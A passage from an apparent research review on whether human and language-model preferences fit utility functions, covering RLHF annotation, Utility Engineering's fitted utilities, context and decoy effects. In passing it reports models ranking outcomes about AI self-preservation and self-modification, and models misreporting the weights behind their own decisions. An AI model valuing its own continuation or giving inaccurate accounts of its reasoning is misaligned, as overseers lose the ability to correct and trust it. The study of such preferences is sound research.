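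The figures need some caution. Smart and colleagues found the papers by looking for citations of four well-known works on training AI systems from human feedback, so it isn't surprising that most used preferences and rewards. Two people read each paper, and they agreed only 75% of the time on whether it defined values and 54% of the time on whether it treated value as one thing or many. Researchers can also use a utility function without believing that people have one. Lambert, for example, uses the Bradley–Terry model while rejecting most of the theory behind it.

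A defender of utility functions can reply that any system that has to act will trade one value off against another. Suppose an assistant follows norms of honesty and kindness, and users ask it to comment on thousands of bad novels. Its responses will show how it weighs bluntness against comfort. An explicit score at least lets people inspect and correct this trade-off.

This is a good reason for developers to measure the trade-offs their systems make, but it doesn't show that one utility function must describe them. The trade-offs would also have to be consistent across every situation, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require. A system could weigh honesty against kindness differently when discussing a novel than when discussing medical test results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system can have consistent preferences within a task without having them across all tasks.

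Norms don't solve the measurement problem either, because someone has to judge whether an answer meets the standard, and that judgement can depend on how the developer asks. Annotators in *PluriHarms* applied a standard when they rated harm, yet their average rating of the nuclear reactor prompt changed with its wording.

### Which context effects to correct, and who decides

With any design, the developer has to decide which changes in preference are mistakes. A useful test is whether the context gives people a reason to value the answer differently, and whether that reason will still apply when someone uses the answer.

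| What changes the preference | Reason to correct it | Reason to respect it |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer appears first | Order doesn't affect quality | None |
| A flawed copy of one answer | A worse copy adds no value to the original | The flaw may draw attention to a real strength |
| A rival answer alongside | Users usually read only one answer | The comparison may reveal something missing |
| Annotators' rising expectations | The answers haven't changed | Users' expectations may be rising too |
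| Who the answer is for | None, if the reader is known | Different readers need different things |

When an annotator prefers A in one format and B in another, developers could also show her both judgements and ask which she stands by. When Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed people about their reversed preferences, most changed an answer but a few refused. Such interviews can separate mistakes from considered views, although an interviewer who pushes for consistency may create a new preference instead of revealing an existing one.

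Developers currently make most of these decisions, often without presenting them as decisions about values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that pooling many people's comparisons doesn't produce a neutral human preference. The result depends on which comparisons the developer collects, how the model treats the labels and what the training loss rewards. Dropping inconsistent annotators or averaging over different formats changes whose judgements count.

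Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the people an AI system affects should negotiate its standards, and that a simple majority is not always the right rule. If most annotators don't recognise a demeaning stereotype, counting every label equally will teach the system that the stereotype is harmless. A developer could give more weight to the people it targets, who are likely to know more about the harm it does. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a system that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

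These proposals also require someone to decide who is affected and when a veto applies. Psychologists can measure how much a preference changes with wording, format or the other options available, and whether people stand by it afterwards, but they can't determine from those measurements alone whose judgement should prevail when people still disagree.

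## Utility functions fitted to language models

In 2025 researchers reported that a single utility function fits a large language model's choices well, and fits better in more capable models. They found this even though language models learn from text that people wrote and then from people's judgements, and so could easily inherit the inconsistencies in human choices. Later studies support much of the 2025 finding, but some fitted utilities change with the task the model is doing.

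### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, usually ten times per order. The 124,750 possible pairs were too many to test, so a program kept choosing pairs that looked close in value or contained outcomes it had rarely tested.

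They then fitted Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that $x$ will win 92% of the time. If the spread of $x$ is 2 instead, the prediction falls to 69%.

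Mazeika and colleagues checked the choices in three ways:

- **Completeness.** They measured how far a model's choices were from an even split, on average.
- **Transitivity.** They drew sets of three outcomes at random and calculated the chance of a cycle. It was below 1% for the largest models, whereas a system with random preferences would produce a cycle 25% of the time.
- **Held-out accuracy.** They tested how often the fitted utilities predicted choices between pairs left out of the fit.

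All three improved as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense". They also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, and report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

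The first check is the weakest because decisiveness isn't the same as completeness. An agent that is indifferent between two options still has complete preferences. The models also had no option to answer "cannot compare", which some people had when choosing between apartments. The low rate of cycles is more impressive, but the list includes both a kayak and an asteroid impact, so many of the comparisons are easy.

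The order of the outcomes also affected the models' choices. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better. But averaging would also help if the models simply had a position bias. If a model picks an outcome 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, averaging gives 60%, though the model doesn't pick the outcome at that rate in either order.

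Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a similar trend in 20 newer models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. They also chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. Several models had large position biases, which the researchers estimated and removed.

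This consistency doesn't show that the people who produced the training data are equally consistent. A reward model's scores can't rank options in a cycle, so training on them could make a system more consistent than the annotators were.

### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the single-utility assumption more strictly. They gave seven open-weight models, including GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B, every pairing of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks were factual, such as judging which city has more people. The other two were judging which joke was funnier and choosing which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma.

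Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition. The language models violated it significantly in nearly every task, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

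That example is a full cycle, which no single set of average utilities can produce. The model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows milder violations because it gives each outcome its own spread of utilities. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and spreads of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. B then beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 83% of the time, which breaks the condition even though each outcome's average utility is fixed.

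Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings, chosen at random. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single one, especially for the sacrifice dilemmas and comparisons of how quickly atoms decay. However, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's answers to the dilemmas, and they still violated the condition, so a mixture doesn't explain every case.

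The extra rankings can also reflect a persistent mistake rather than different values. The mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city size included two rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, that put Denver third in the United States. The main ranking put Denver 41st, and it is actually 19th.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers to the dilemmas. One ranking, with 59% of the weight, favored children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives. Those answers came from many people, each of whom may have had a single ranking, whereas a language model would be one system switching between rankings.

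### The same choices in different tasks

Mazeika and colleagues checked that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions, changed the labels or added unrelated software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The models could reason briefly before answering.

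Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, AI systems' powers, AI self-preservation and world events. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs 20 times in each of the five contexts, which gave 122,500 choices per model. They then fitted separate utilities for each context, with "no change" set to zero.

The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Outcomes involving world events, such as nuclear war, changed rank least, and those involving animal welfare and human lives changed most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions in the school essay, two in the video script and none in the other three contexts.

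A separate experiment compared these shifts with the effects of wording and random sampling. Models ranked 15 countries on qualities such as how interesting their culture is. In Llama 3.3 70B, 37% of the comparisons between contexts showed a significant difference, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in temperature, which controls how random the output is.

The distances between utilities were less stable across contexts than their order. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in every context. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. This measure can't fall below 1 and random error pushes it up, so some variation would appear even if context had no effect. The ratio is also very sensitive when one outcome is worth about as much as "no change", because a shift in that outcome's utility from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles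 or halves the ratio.

Even so, small shifts in utility can have a large effect on the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues reported. They fitted the utility of $N$ lives with the curve $a\ln N + b$. If two countries have the same $a$ but different values of $b$, the number of lives in one country that equals one life in the other is

$$N = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}.$$

A gap of $2.3a$ gives a rate of ten lives to one, while a gap of $1.6a$ gives five to one. Showing how many lives a model would trade therefore requires much more precise utilities than showing which lives it ranks higher.

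Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences measured this way are specific to a context, not fixed properties of a model. This includes the condition with no task, whose rankings were among the most different from the others. But their study doesn't separate changes in a model's values from changes in what it predicts readers want, and the second could occur without the first, just as a student might write a school essay defending a view she doesn't hold. The distinction hardly matters to anyone deploying the model, because its choices change either way, but it does matter for claims about the model's own values.

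### Order, framing and decoy effects

Itay Itzhak and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained to follow instructions, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed decoy effects and other human biases more strongly than models without that training. Later models still respond to irrelevant features of a choice, though not always as people do.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes experiments in which models chose products. For a small test with three products at a time, it estimates by how many percentage points each feature changed a product's chance of being chosen.

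| Model | Listed first | Carries a nudge | Cheapest | Highest rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −30.8 | +9.5 | +54.2 | +90.9 |
| o3 | −31.7 | +4.9 | +42.4 | +98.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −20.9 | +24.0 | +54.9 | +74.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −16.1 | +25.1 | +42.9 | +73.9 |

Ratings mattered most, but being listed first made GPT-5 and o3 about 31 percentage points less likely to choose a product. The position effect for Claude Sonnet 4 and the nudge effect for o3 were not statistically significant.

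Framing has large effects too. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product after a cue about pleasure as after a cue about usefulness. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%. This change isn't necessarily inconsistent, because wanting a treat is a reason to buy something better. Paying with a gift card instead of from a current account is a weaker reason, and it raised the rate by 36%.

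Models may also copy human preferences that are irrelevant to the question. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and Qwen and found that they chose a safe option more or less often depending on whether the amount was in a currency that people tend to prefer. The type of currency mattered about as much as the amount.

The most recent decoy test, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), found a similarity effect instead of an attraction effect. It tested a system called Jev on labelling tasks with known correct answers and added a third label. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 10%, whereas an attraction effect would have lowered them. In one set of banking questions, adding a near-copy of an existing label changed the top choice for 15% of items, compared with 5% to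 6% for other added labels. Because these tasks had correct answers and Jev may not work like a general-purpose language model, the result is weak evidence about how decoys affect choices that depend on values.

### Utilities outside the original questions

In *Utility Engineering*, the held-out pairs contained the same outcomes in the same question format as the pairs used for fitting. High accuracy on them therefore shows that the answers follow one ranking in that format, but the ranking needn't be by value. For example, Gemma 4 31B's answers about which city has more people also fit a single ranking, but this isn't evidence that it prefers large cities.

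Asking about preferences in only one format can also hide conflicts between answers. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people's choices between gambles can fit a consistent ranking and still disagree with the values they state for those gambles. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Naama Rozen and colleagues, who found that the apparent consistency of language models' values depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

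A stronger test would fit utilities to pairwise choices and then use them, without refitting, to predict a model's ratings, its choices among three options, its choices within different tasks and its actions. Researchers could compare the predictions in each setting with those from utilities fitted to data from that setting. If the original utilities predicted almost as well in every setting, that would be good evidence for a unified representation. If they predicted only the order of the outcomes, the model would have a stable ranking but not the stable distances between outcomes that RLHF relies on.

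Researchers have run parts of this test in several studies. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This supports the idea that the same scale underlies both these answers and the choices used to fit the utilities, although both are only stated choices.

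Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared models' stated values with their decisions. They asked GPT-5 and other models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and separately for a diagnosis, with the option to defer. From the answers, they estimated how heavily each model weighted a missed disease relative to a false alarm. If a model gives a missed disease four times the weight of a false alarm and can't defer, it should diagnose the disease whenever the probability is above 20%. If it reports giving a missed disease nine times the weight, the threshold should be 10%. Many models' decisions were fairly consistent with some weighting, but all the models had trouble reporting the weighting that best explained their decisions.

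In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models do better work for outcomes with higher fitted utility. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy across seven models. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Blind AI judges preferred the work written for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work enough for the judges to notice.

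This is strong evidence against treating a fitted utility as a general motive. The choices may still have been meaningful, since a surgeon can care more about one patient than another and operate equally well on both. Some consequences did affect the quality of the work. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the work to work written with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time.

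*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) is the closest attempt at the full test. It used 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks to measure how much weight language models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also estimated these weights from the models' moves in three games about shared resources. The weights from the standard tests didn't consistently predict moves in the games, but a behavioural model fitted to one game helped predict moves in the others. The behavioural models include habits such as repeating the previous move, so stable habits rather than stable preferences could explain some of the success across games.
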